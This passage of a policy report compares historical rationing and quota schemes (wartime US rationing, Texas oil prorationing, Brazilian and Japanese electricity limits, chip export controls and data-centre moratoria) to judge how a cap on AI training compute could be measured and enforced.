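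Professional criminals dominated the illegal petrol trade, but much of the black market in meat operated inside ordinary shops. A butcher could sell a regular customer meat without coupons, or charge more than the legal price, and nobody outside the shop would know. American Magazine's *Ration Cheaters* (1943) cites a count of more than 1,000 lawsuits in ten weeks, apparently over meat alone, from the head of enforcement at the US Office of Price Administration.

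The Office of Price Administration (OPA) had between 2,000 and 5,000 investigators at various times. Even at the peak, that was only one for about every 26,000 people. The agency also had 500 to 1,000 attorneys and many thousands of part-time volunteers. According to the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, the OPA charged one business in fifteen with illegal transactions and gave some kind of warning to one in five. The OPA's *Ration Order No. 5A*, which set the rules for petrol, provided for criminal prosecutions, suspension orders and inspections of dealers' records.

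The OPA had too few investigators to make the system work if most people had refused to cooperate. DocsTeach's *Help Your OPA Fight Inflation* describes how the agency tried to persuade the public to avoid the black market and buy from shops that followed the rules. The government ended petrol rationing in August 1945, as soon as Japan surrendered, and meat rationing that November.

### Texas oil

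Texas, by contrast, had too much oil. Drillers discovered the huge East Texas field in October 1930, during the Depression, and by the following June it was producing more than 300,000 barrels a day. The price of oil fell as low as 10 cents a barrel, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission.

Under the rule of capture, producers legally owned whatever oil came up through their wells, even if it had flowed from under a neighbour's land. Anyone who pumped slowly therefore lost oil to those who pumped fast. Rapid pumping also damaged the field for everyone by reducing the underground pressure that pushes oil to the surface.

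The Railroad Commission, which regulated the Texas oil industry, tried to impose production quotas, but producers sued and judges repeatedly blocked its orders. The legislature had refused to let the commission limit production to what the market could absorb. A case could take six months to two years, and the producer who had sued could run the wells at full capacity in the meantime.

In August 1931 Governor Ross Sterling declared martial law and sent the National Guard to shut down the East Texas oil field. *Martial Law* (1931), in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, said the troops were enforcing a cut of 468,000 barrels a day, or two-thirds of the previous flow. According to Time's *East Texas Prorated*, the field reopened after 19 days with a limit of 225 barrels a day for each of its roughly 1,800 wells. That allowed a total of about 405,000 barrels a day, close to the Texas Railroad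 Commission's target of 400,000.

At first the cap raised the price of crude from 2 cents to 85 cents a barrel almost overnight, according to *The Oil Wars*. But the higher price also made each illegal barrel worth far more, and producers began to exceed their quotas even with soldiers in the field. Smugglers took the illegal production, known as "hot oil", across state lines.

The quota was also badly designed. A strong well on a large property had the same limit as a weak one on a small plot, so its owner had more reason to cheat. The rule rewarded drilling too, because each new well brought another 225 barrels a day. By the time the Supreme Court ruled against Sterling's use of martial law in December 1932, the field had 9,300 wells, which could legally have produced 2.1 million barrels a day, more than five times the original target of 400,000. To meet that target, the commission would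 have had to cut the limit to about 43 barrels a well.

The ruling left the commission to police all those wells without armed support. Its inspectors were poorly qualified, and producers intimidated them. By then the legislature had allowed the commission to consider market demand, but some producers still won injunctions from federal judges and others ignored the quotas. Most producers were trying to comply, and they were losing money and oil to those who weren't. *History of the East Texas Oil Field* (Silvey, 2009) covers the period after martial law under the heading "The Collapse of Law Enforcement". Comparison with Oklahoma had already embarrassed Texas, because Governor William Murray had sent troops into that state's oilfields two weeks before Sterling did, and East Texas operators had praised Murray's courage.

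The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 then let the president ban interstate shipments of hot oil, meaning oil produced in excess of state quotas. In January 1935, in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, the Supreme Court struck down this provision because Congress had not said when or why the president should use it. The case also revealed that officials had accidentally deleted a related rule against exceeding the quotas while amending the industry's code, and had gone on enforcing it for about a year.

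Congress responded in less than seven weeks. The Connally Hot Oil Act, which became law on 22 February 1935, banned the shipments directly instead of leaving the decision to the president. *Connally Hot Oil Act of 1935* describes the law's purpose as protecting interstate and foreign commerce from "contraband oil". Federal officials no longer had to catch each producer at the well, because they could now require shippers to prove that their oil was legal, and pipelines and railways were much easier to watch than thousands of wells.

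In 1937 four federal courts upheld the Connally Hot Oil Act. The Act was due to expire that June, but a bill before the Senate Finance Committee in February proposed to remove the expiry date (*Regulation of Shipment of Petroleum in Interstate Commerce and Foreign Commerce*, 1937). Congress instead extended the Act, then made it permanent in 1942.

### Brazil's electricity quotas

In 2001 Brazil got about 95 percent of its electricity from hydroelectric dams, and several dry years had nearly emptied its reservoirs. From June the government told three-quarters of the country's 170 million people to cut their electricity use by 20 percent, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Brazil's energy crisis complicates progress in gas, power markets, but outlook brightening* (2001).

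Quotas spread the burden more evenly than cutting off each district in turn would have, and they let each household or business decide what to give up. According to a presentation published by the International Energy Agency (IEA), about 40 percent of local power lines served essential users such as hospitals, and engineers could not cut those lines. Customers on the other lines would have gone without power for 10 to 16 hours a day.

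The utilities based quotas on customers' metered use in 2000. Those readings predated the crisis, so nobody could inflate them to get a larger quota. Wartime claimants in the United States could overstate their needs, because the Board had asked them how much they would need.

During Brazil's 2001 power rationing, President Fernando Henrique Cardoso initially ordered officials to replace planned heavy fines with bonuses after protests, including by members of his own coalition (Oil & Gas Journal, *Analysts say Brazil power rationing to cut growth 1.5%*). But the final rules included both rewards and penalties. The smallest household users did not have to make cuts and received a bonus of two reais for every real they saved. Heavier users paid surcharges if they exceeded their quotas, and could lose power for three days after a first violation and six after a second. Companies that used less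 than their quotas could sell the difference (Down To Earth, *Brazil*, 2001).

The national bar association challenged the surcharges, and the new president of the Supreme Court called them "confiscation", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Critics assail Brazil's electric power rationing plan*. The court still let them stand. If it had blocked them early, the government would have had to rely on disconnections and goodwill when it most needed quick results.

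After three months of electricity rationing in Brazil, savings were still lower than the government had hoped, and it offered new incentives to customers who cut their use by more than 20 percent (edie's *Brazil tries to stamp out its continuing energy ills*). But the programme did avoid general blackouts, and average household consumption fell by roughly a fifth in the areas with quotas. The government relaxed some targets in December as the rains refilled the reservoirs, and it ended rationing after nine months.

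Much of the reduction outlasted the quotas. Ten years later, average household consumption was still about 11 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, around half of the original reduction. This may be partly because people had bought more efficient equipment. One shop assistant told Down To Earth that demand for fluorescent lighting had risen by 1,000 percent.

### Japan's limits on large power users

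The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 knocked out many power stations serving eastern Japan, including the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japan's Cabinet Secretariat (2011) estimated that supply that summer would fall 7.3 percent short of the previous summer's peak demand. The government asked all customers in the Tokyo and Tohoku regions to use 15 percent less electricity, but made the cut compulsory only for those with contracts for 500 kilowatts or more.

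From 1 July, these large customers had to keep their weekday consumption between 9 a.m. and 8 p.m. at least 15 percent below the previous summer's level. Their utilities already had the meter readings for both years. According to a Japanese government presentation published by the IEA, officials asked each company to write its own reduction plan, and used the law to make sure that the plans worked and that companies shared the burden fairly. Small businesses received advice and examples of how to save power.

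Japan's 2011 limits on electricity use were its first in 37 years, and the maximum fine for deliberate violations was only 1 million yen, or about $12,000. One reader commenting on Japan Today's *Power usage restrictions implemented for first time in 37 years* called the fine "bird feed" for many companies. Another replied that public shaming would hurt a violator more. I think the second reader was probably closer to the truth, because companies made costly changes. *Japan starts mandatory power saving drive* (Flin, 2011) reports that they changed working hours and moved production to weekends.

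Peak demand on Tokyo Electric's network fell from about 60 gigawatts in the summer of 2010 to about 49 in 2011, a drop of 18 percent. The legal limits were not the only cause, because households and small businesses also saved power voluntarily and the earthquake had disrupted industry. The region avoided the blackouts that the government had feared, and officials lifted the limits in early September, about two weeks early.

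### What would carry over to AI companies

The table compares the five controls. The governments of Brazil and Japan deliberately allowed the main alternatives to cutting consumption.

| Control | Whom it covered | How officials measured use | Main sanctions | Main ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metals | About a dozen agencies and thousands of plants | Allotment numbers and mill reports | Loss of supplies; prison | Inflated requests |
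| Petrol and meat | The whole population | Coupons | Suspension of dealers; prison | Forged coupons; secret sales |
| Texas oil | Operators of 1,800 to 9,300 wells | Field inspections, then shipping documents | Closure by troops; later, a federal ban on shipments | Secret pumping; lawsuits |
| Brazilian electricity | Most homes and businesses | Meters | Surcharges; disconnection | Buying other companies' savings |
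| Japanese electricity | Large power users | Meters | Small fines; bad publicity | Moving work to weekends |

A cap on frontier training would cover perhaps five to ten companies, fewer than any of these controls covered. Their size would make them easy to find. Japan's threshold of 500 kilowatts would power only about 500 H100s, so the 100,000-chip company in the earlier example would use about 200 times as much. With so few companies to monitor, a government could station a whole team inside every frontier developer, whereas the OPA could spare one investigator for 26,000 people.

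Having only a few companies to watch would not guarantee honest reporting. The aluminium office deceived the War Production Board for six months, and a temporary cap on AI training might last no longer than that. Misreporting would also be harder to detect, because outsiders cannot easily count an AI company's experiments, whereas the Board could compare the office's requests with the number of aircraft that factories delivered.

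The comparison with electricity is weakest on metering. The utility owns the power meter, which measures exactly what the government wants to limit. A meter would work just as well for a cap on data-centre capacity, but it cannot show whether a chip is training a new model or serving customers. Compute is more like steel, which looks the same whether it is going into a tank or a refrigerator. The Board issued about 400 orders banning scarce materials from particular products, and had to inspect companies' own records to enforce them. A regulator who wanted to limit only training or research would also need to inspect companies' records.

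Companies could also abuse exemptions for particular uses. If a cap left safety research unrestricted, they would have a strong incentive to describe ordinary experiments as safety research, just as wartime contractors claimed the top rating for every order. The AI Futures Project's rule would reduce this risk by requiring companies to publish the safety work they count. Limits on single training runs could be evaded too. Texas producers responded to quotas on each well by drilling more wells, and a developer could similarly split one large run into several smaller ones, unless the law added them together.

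Fines on the scale of those in Japan or wartime America would be trivial for a frontier developer. But even a three-month suspension, the usual minimum under the Board's suspension orders, would cost a company with 100,000 idle chips hundreds of millions of dollars. However, a government that depends on a company's models for defence or intelligence might be reluctant to suspend that company, just as officials in Blount's account closed cases for the sake of the war effort.

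Public support may be the hardest feature to reproduce. Most Americans accepted rationing as part of fighting a war. Brazilians and Japanese could see the electricity shortage for themselves and knew that the lights would go out if too many people ignored the limits. Cheating could not create more electricity. AI companies under a cap, by contrast, would still have their chips and could start a larger run at any time. The danger the cap was meant to prevent would be uncertain and disputed, while a company that broke the cap could gain an advantage within months.

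That makes Texas the closest parallel in terms of incentives. Producers there could always pump more oil, and those who held back lost some of their oil to competitors. But most were willing to accept quotas that applied to everyone, much as the heads of several AI companies now say they would slow down if their rivals did. The oil producers' cooperation depended on seeing the rules enforced against others. So a government introducing a cap should probably spend its first weeks checking every major developer, before any of them concludes that the others are cheating.

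AI developers would be easier to police than Texas oil producers were in some ways. They operate a few very large sites, buy most of their chips from a few suppliers, and are unlikely to threaten inspectors with violence. The Connally Act worked partly because it moved enforcement from the wells to the pipelines and railways. The chip supply chain could offer similar checkpoints for enforcing a long cap, but these would help much less with a cap of a few months because companies already own enough chips to train large models.

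Lawsuits could weaken a cap on compute or chips as much as they weakened the controls in Texas. Producers there kept their wells open for up to two years while judges considered their cases, which is longer than many temporary caps would last. In Brazil, courts upheld the surcharges within weeks, so the government could use them while they were still needed.

The biggest difference between Brazil's electricity controls and a cap on AI training compute is the effect of efficiency gains. Brazilians who switched to efficient light bulbs helped the government meet its goal of saving electricity. AI companies that learned to train better models with less compute would undermine the cap while still complying with it, and they would keep using those methods after it ended, just as Brazilian households kept their efficient bulbs.

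## How well have limits on chips and data centres held?

Governments have also limited chips and data centres directly. These limits resemble a compute cap more closely than petrol or electricity rationing does, but they have held only in part. Japan cut its output of memory chips in 1987, but only under pressure from the United States. American export controls have kept most advanced AI chips out of China since 2022, though smugglers have supplied roughly a third of the computing power there. Cities and states that froze data-centre construction mostly stopped new projects within their borders, but developers kept building elsewhere.

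### Japan's memory chips

In the early 1980s Japanese companies overtook American ones in DRAM, the chips that serve as a computer's working memory. Then demand collapsed. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) reports that the price of a 256-kilobit chip fell from about $31 in early 1984 to $3 by mid-1985. Nearly every American company that sold DRAM on the open market stopped making it, and several chipmakers accused their Japanese competitors of dumping, or selling abroad below cost.

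The United States and Japan signed a five-year agreement on semiconductors in September 1986. The United States suspended its dumping cases, and Japan promised to monitor the prices its companies charged for chips in America and other countries. Both governments agreed to avoid policies that encouraged "inordinate increases" in production capacity, according to the text in The Wire China's *Japan US Semiconductor Agreement* (2024). The agreement did not set a production quota.

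Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) tried to limit chip output through "administrative guidance", official requests that companies had no legal duty to follow. According to GATT's *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988), a panel report on a European complaint under the main trade treaty of the time, MITI surveyed chipmakers and their customers every quarter, published a forecast of demand, and urged each company to keep its production in line with it. Companies that failed to report their export prices risked a fine or up to six months in prison, but it was legal to sell too cheaply or produce too much.

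The guidance failed for the first few months. Companies kept producing more than their customers needed, and traders sold surplus chips abroad at low prices on a grey market. In January 1987 MITI lowered the shipment value above which exporters needed a licence from ¥1 million (about $6,500) to ¥50,000 (about $330), which brought small traders under its supervision. Licence applications almost doubled, and some licences took months.

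In an announcement reproduced by The American Presidency Project, President Reagan then blamed Japan's "inability to enforce" the agreement and threatened tariffs on up to $300 million of Japanese exports. The tariffs took effect in April 1987. That month Japan told Washington that it had used administrative guidance "to achieve production cut-backs" and was "squeezing out grey market transactions".

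This time the limits held. Nobody had caught a Japanese producer selling below the American floor price outside Japan since the tariffs began, according to a 1988 report in the Los Angeles Times. The Los Angeles Times' *Microchip Talks Generate Heat but Little Else* reports that Reagan lifted some of the tariffs but kept $165 million worth in place because Japan had not opened its own market.

Prices rose too, though it is hard to say how much of the rise the agreement caused. Singapore told the GATT panel that its companies were paying $2.70 for a DRAM chip that had cost $1.80, and Brazil reported increases of 10 to 25 percent. Reason's *When the Chips Are Down* says prices more than doubled, and cites an estimate by the economist Kenneth Flamm that this added over $100 to the price of a $600 computer. The Heritage Foundation's *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire* says chips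 cost American computer makers 30 to 40 percent more. All of these sources opposed the agreement. World demand for chips was also soaring by 1988, as the Los Angeles Times' *Japan, U.S. to Discuss GATT Chip Ruling* notes, and would have raised prices anyway.

The delay is probably the most important part of this history for a temporary cap. Reliable compliance began seven months after the agreement was signed, so a six-month cap enforced in the same way would have expired before then. MITI also had the advantage that chipmakers as a group earned more when they all produced less. A limit on AI chip production might similarly let manufacturers charge more for each chip, but a training cap would not compensate developers in this way.

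Each chipmaker still stood to gain by overproducing while the others held back. The same problem undermined the Texas oil quotas, but MITI could manage it because it saw every company's costs and prices. Japan told the panel that monitoring helped to "stamp out suspicion among companies that others were cheating".

The high prices also attracted producers that MITI did not control. Some American companies went back to making memory chips, and South Korean firms, especially Samsung, expanded quickly. Such competition would matter much less under a cap of a few months, because a new chip factory takes years to build.

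The GATT panel ruled in March 1988 that Japan's measures were illegal export restrictions even though the guidance was not binding. A year later, Japan announced that it would check export prices only after the chips had shipped (Raghavan, 1989). Countries that agreed to limit exports of AI chips could face a similar complaint, though they could invoke the treaty's national security exception. This case took about two years from the European request for a panel to Japan's change of policy, so a short-lived limit might end before anyone had to change it.

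### How many AI chips reached China?

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The best-known estimate of smuggling is that about 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024. It comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In 2023, Grunewald and Fist had given even odds that the figure would exceed 12,500.

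The 140,000 is the middle of a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Grunewald and Fist extrapolated from known cases with a model that multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which reuses part of the model, gives the plausible ranges as 38 to 150 sellers and about 200 to 12,000 chips each. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The advertised stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but sellers may exaggerate, and the researchers call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

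Epoch AI's newer, higher estimate puts the total computing power smuggled by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Most of it arrived in 2025, when smugglers moved about three times as much computing power as in 2024, partly because they had switched to newer chips.

Epoch AI reached this figure by combining the estimate based on sellers with a second based on chips that went missing outside China. Public allegations cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly nine-tenths of them in two cases. Epoch AI then assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10 and 80 percent of all diverted chips, most likely about a quarter. The result depends heavily on this assumption, which is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

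Smuggled chips made up only about 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but about a third of China's, so they increased China's stock by half. At its 2025 growth rate, the world's stock grows by that much in a little over four months. Even a 3 percent leak could defeat a cap on training if the chips ended up in one place, because it amounts to 660,000 H100s, enough for six training runs of the size in the earlier example.

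Smugglers responded quickly to changes in the rules. In April 2025, the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Within about three months, smugglers had moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China.

### Prosecutions and enforcement staff

The largest prosecution so far began in March 2026, when the Justice Department charged three people in a case involving Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors allege the three diverted $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that was sending them on to China. Servers worth $510 million allegedly reached China in April and May 2025 alone.

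The 2025 smuggling cases were far smaller. The Hao Global case involved 1,776 H100s, and the ALX Solutions case involved about 1,600. In November 2025 prosecutors charged a group with smuggling chips through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Charges then became more frequent, and CyberScoop counted six men charged within three weeks in spring 2026. Singapore has brought its own case against three men over servers worth $390 million.

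Smugglers typically set up a shell company in a country such as Malaysia, import the chips legally, relabel them and ship them to China. The company then disappears, as Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Some sellers have labelled their shipments as tea or toys. A frontier developer could not disappear in this way because it has a few very large sites.

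Enforcement has been thin. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia when Grunewald and Fist wrote. It reportedly had only two Mandarin speakers on its staff in 2024. Chinese law and an agreement with Beijing limit its investigations inside China. The bureau's annual budget was $191 million, and the White House had asked for $313 million. Grunewald and Fist calculate that three reported deals probably earned smugglers more than twice the bureau's annual enforcement budget.

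The law also gives sellers little reason to look closely at their customers, because exporters commit a crime only if they break the rules wilfully. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

A simple comparison of chip counts revealed one suspected diversion. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's records of the company's sites showed only about 86,000. The gap does not prove that the other 50,000 went to China. A government enforcing a domestic cap could make the same comparison for every large developer, and could also enter the buildings and demand an explanation. American officials lack those powers across Asia, so the smuggling figures probably overstate how many chips would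 go missing under a domestic cap.

### How much did the controls slow Chinese developers?

There is good evidence that Chinese developers wanted more chips than they could get. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports tighter controls, points out that Huawei could make only about 200,000 AI chips a year, while Chinese demand for the H20 alone was an estimated 1.8 million. It also cites DeepSeek's chief executive, who called the controls the biggest barrier to Chinese AI progress.

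Despite the shortage, a well-funded laboratory could probably have afforded smuggled chips. Grunewald and Fist found that in 2024 these cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. Epoch AI is less sure about the price, and says resellers may have charged 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturers' price.

The effect on AI models is harder to measure. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The controls cannot explain the whole gap, since it also reflects how well developers used their chips, and Chinese companies might have been behind anyway. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* concludes that export controls can slow China but not stop it. It compares them with Western controls on technology exports during the Cold War, which delayed the other side's progress without preventing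 it.

Chinese companies also got around the controls by renting chips in other countries, which was generally legal. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out these rented chips. On 17 November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Chinese companies had rented computing power to train models, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. By then the original controls were four years old. A domestic cap would have to cover rented chips from the first day, because an American developer could switch to a cloud provider far faster than it could build a data centre.

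### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would direct the Commerce Department to impose the requirement. A companion measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents for at least 18 months.

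The favoured method of checking a chip's location measures how long the chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server at a known location. The chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be within 100 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer without copying the chip's secret key to another device.

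Nvidia objected that such features could become backdoors or "kill switches" that let outsiders spy on chips or disable them. Trade associations argued that nobody had tested the technology on a global scale, that it would make American chips less competitive, and that some data centres have no outside network connection. Other critics worried about privacy and compared the plan with the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that gave police a way to read private messages.

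CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill explicitly does not require kill switches, and that location software does not need to see what a chip is computing. The location check would locate a chip only to within about 50 miles, and isolated data centres could use on-site audits instead. Supporters also expect tracking to help American exporters, because the government could then allow sales to countries it now considers too risky.

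On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are for government audits. This considerably weakened the argument that tracking chips is impractical.

A more serious weakness is that the bill would leave most of the checking to the companies that sell the chips. CAIS Action Fund presents this as a protection against government surveillance, but it also quotes David Sacks, the White House adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. A chip that stops responding may be broken or switched off, so someone would have to inspect it in person. With six officers for most of Asia, the government could not have checked many.

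Under a domestic cap, location checks would mainly help enforce limits on where companies may keep their chips. An inspector could confirm that 100,000 registered chips were still at their declared site. Like electricity meters, the checks would not show whether the chips were training a model. The act as proposed also covers only chips that leave the United States.

### Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam

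Data centres are much harder to smuggle than chips. Developers have responded to local freezes on construction by suing, waiting or building elsewhere. The table lists four freezes by cities, states and countries.

| Place | What it stopped | What it left alone | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 2019–2022 | New data centres | Existing and approved sites | Selective approvals, with strict efficiency standards |
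| Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer, 2019–2020 | New data centres | Projects that already had permits | Designated zones and limits on growth in power use |
| Dublin, 2021–2025 | New connections to the electricity grid | Sites with existing grid contracts | A rule that new sites must supply generating capacity |
| New York State, from July 2026 | State environmental permits for sites of 50 megawatts or more | Local permits, completed applications and several exempt uses | Still in force in December 2026 |

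All three foreign freezes began because of pressure on land or electricity, and governments replaced them with permanent rules. Singapore reopened cautiously, choosing four proposals in 2023 that would together add about 80 megawatts to the more than 1,000 already there.

Much of the demand had meanwhile moved to Johor, across the border in Malaysia. Johor had about 10 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2021, and by 2024 it had well over a gigawatt in operation, under construction or planned. Singapore's freeze was one reason, but land and power are also cheaper in Johor, and demand for AI was rising everywhere. Still, this is the clearest case of leakage from a data-centre freeze. Malaysia later became one of the places where Chinese companies rented the chips they could not import.

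Data centres around Dublin kept growing while the grid operator was refusing new connections there, mainly because officials had already approved the growth. Data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2024 as operators filled sites for which they already had contracts. A national freeze on construction would allow similar growth if it exempted approved projects, and a cap of a year or two might end before those projects were completed.

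Amsterdam's pause on new data centres lasted only a year, too short to show much about its effect on construction, but the city used the time to write new rules. The Dutch government later restricted the largest data centres nationwide, with exceptions for two northern areas that already had some.

### The American moratoria of 2026

Local freezes on data centres have spread quickly in the United States. By June 2026, local governments had adopted over 300 bans or moratoria since 2023, most of them in 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*). A broader count that includes other regulations rose from 28 in December 2025 to nearly 600 a year later (Lansing, 2026, *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?*). In 2026, 46 of 47 local votes favoured tighter control, including votes against proposals to encourage data centres (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities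 move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

State legislatures have been more hesitant. Lawmakers in at least 11 states had introduced moratorium bills by March, including one in Vermont that would last until July 2030, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). Maine's legislature passed a freeze on data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

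New York became the first state with a data-centre moratorium on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62. The order is narrower than the one-year ban on large data centres described in news reports. It suspends only certain environmental permits that the state has discretion to refuse, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). A project that needs only local permits can go ahead. The order has no fixed end date and lasts until officials finish a study of data centres' environmental effects.

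Sites just under the 50-megawatt threshold can also go ahead, and each could power very roughly 50,000 H100s. The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, education, medical care or research. A developer might argue that a site used only to train experimental models is a research facility. A national freeze meant to slow AI would need to cover such sites explicitly.

New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill in June, with a 20-megawatt threshold. In December the bill had still not become law, and supporters were rallying for Governor Hochul to sign it (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*).

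New York's freeze can have only a small effect on the national supply of compute. The state had 205 megawatts of large data centres in operation, compared with 7,036 in Texas and 17,378 in Virginia, according to *New York's Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* (Getlen, 2026). Developers planned another 9,797 megawatts in New York, about 7 percent of the total planned in the three states. Digital Realty, a data-centre operator, told Reuters that the pause would probably push investment out of the state (*New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium*, 2026). This forecast is plausible but untested, since the order was less than five months old in early December.

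Local bans may miss much of the construction because they are mostly in metropolitan areas, while about two-thirds of new facilities are planned for rural ones (Tilton, 2026, *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*). More than 30 local governments in North Carolina have paused development since February, and Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences* raises the possibility that projects will move to neighbouring counties. A national cap would prevent such moves within the country, but companies could still build abroad, as they did when Singapore stopped approving new sites.

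Hill County became the first county in Texas to adopt a moratorium on data centres, and a developer sued for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally lack zoning powers. The commissioners rescinded the moratorium after two weeks, and the developer dropped the case in return for $100,000 in legal fees, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*. Nearby Hood County rejected a moratorium after a state senator threatened legal action.

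In another lawsuit, ECO TIP West says it relied on a zoning permit to put more than $11 million into a planned 750-megawatt site in Chatham County, North Carolina, before the county imposed its moratorium. In a California case, a developer argues that Imperial County's emergency freeze requires proof of a "current and immediate threat" to the public, and that local opposition is not enough. Congress could avoid the dispute over local powers by passing a clear national law, but developers could still sue over money they had already spent in reliance on permits.

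Moratoria that have survived have often lasted longer than planned. Edmond, Oklahoma, voted unanimously in November to extend its pause until June 2027. St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for one year in August 2025, and Farmington Voice's *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans* now lists the ban as permanent.

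## How should a cap be measured and divided into quotas?

Most of the data-centre freezes used megawatts, which are easy to check but don't measure training. A cap on training needs a unit that measures it more directly, and a way to divide the permitted total among companies. For a cap of a few months, the most workable choice is probably a quarterly FLOP budget for each company, based on what it used before the cap was announced, plus a limit on single runs.

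### Four possible units

| Unit | What an inspector checks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per training run | Logs of each large run | Experiments; models that a company builds up over several runs |
| FLOP per company per quarter | Every chip the company owns or rents, and what it is doing | Compute that friendly companies use on its behalf |
| Share of a company's compute | The same, but only as proportions | Growth in the company's total |
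| Chips delivered | Suppliers' shipping records | Chips that companies already have |

None of the four captures better algorithms, which need a separate adjustment.

Suppose a company may use up to 10^26 FLOP a quarter on everything except serving outside customers. Under that budget, the company in the earlier example could keep about a third of its 100,000 chips on research all quarter. The budget would cover experiments, failed runs and finished models, so officials would rarely need to decide where one run ends and another begins. They would still have to decide what counts as serving a customer.

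Inspectors could avoid measuring utilisation by counting every chip-hour at the chip's peak speed. The 100,000 chips would then use up 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP of the budget in 90 days, whether they achieved 20 percent of their peak or 40 percent. This is much easier to check, but a company at 40 percent would get twice as much training out of the same budget as one at 20 percent, which favours experienced developers. The budget would also have to be larger to allow the same amount of work.

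Measurement is also complicated because chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit ones. American export rules account for this with "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits. An H100 scores about 15,800 either way. TPP measures a chip's capacity rather than its use, so it suits limits on deliveries. But a training cap could use the same weighting and count an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one.

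### Counting rules

**Fine-tuning** is a problem mainly for limits on single runs. If the law counts only new compute, a developer can stop just below the limit and call the rest fine-tuning. If it also counts the compute used for earlier versions of the model, it restricts developers who added very little. A university that spent 10^20 FLOP adapting DeepSeek-R1 would have that model's 4 × 10^24 FLOP counted toward its total, which is four times the limit in the Scher agreement. The law could ignore additions below, say, 1 percent of the original compute, as long as repeated additions were counted together. Under a company budget, only the university's own 10^20 FLOP would count.

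In reinforcement learning, generating the model's attempts at a task looks like inference, so a rule that counts only the steps that change parameters would leave it out. By a common approximation, a model with N parameters uses 2N FLOP to generate a token (a word or part of one) and 6N to train on it. If a developer generates four attempts for each one it trains on, generation uses 8N FLOP for every 6N used in training, and the rule would leave out 57 percent of the compute.

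Synthetic data, meaning training material generated by another model, can take more compute to generate than to train on. If the model being trained has N parameters and the generating model has ten times as many, each token takes 20N operations to generate and 6N to train on. A per-run limit would have to assign the compute used for generation to a training run, and divide it when five models train on the same text. A company-wide compute budget would count it once, when the text is generated.

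A budget would still miss data that companies made before the cap began or obtained from outside. The AI Futures Project considers stockpiling one of the biggest weaknesses of a full pause. It would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data or on logs from serving customers. Auditors could also record each company's stock of synthetic data on the first day and, when the company used that data, count the compute originally spent making it against the company's budget.

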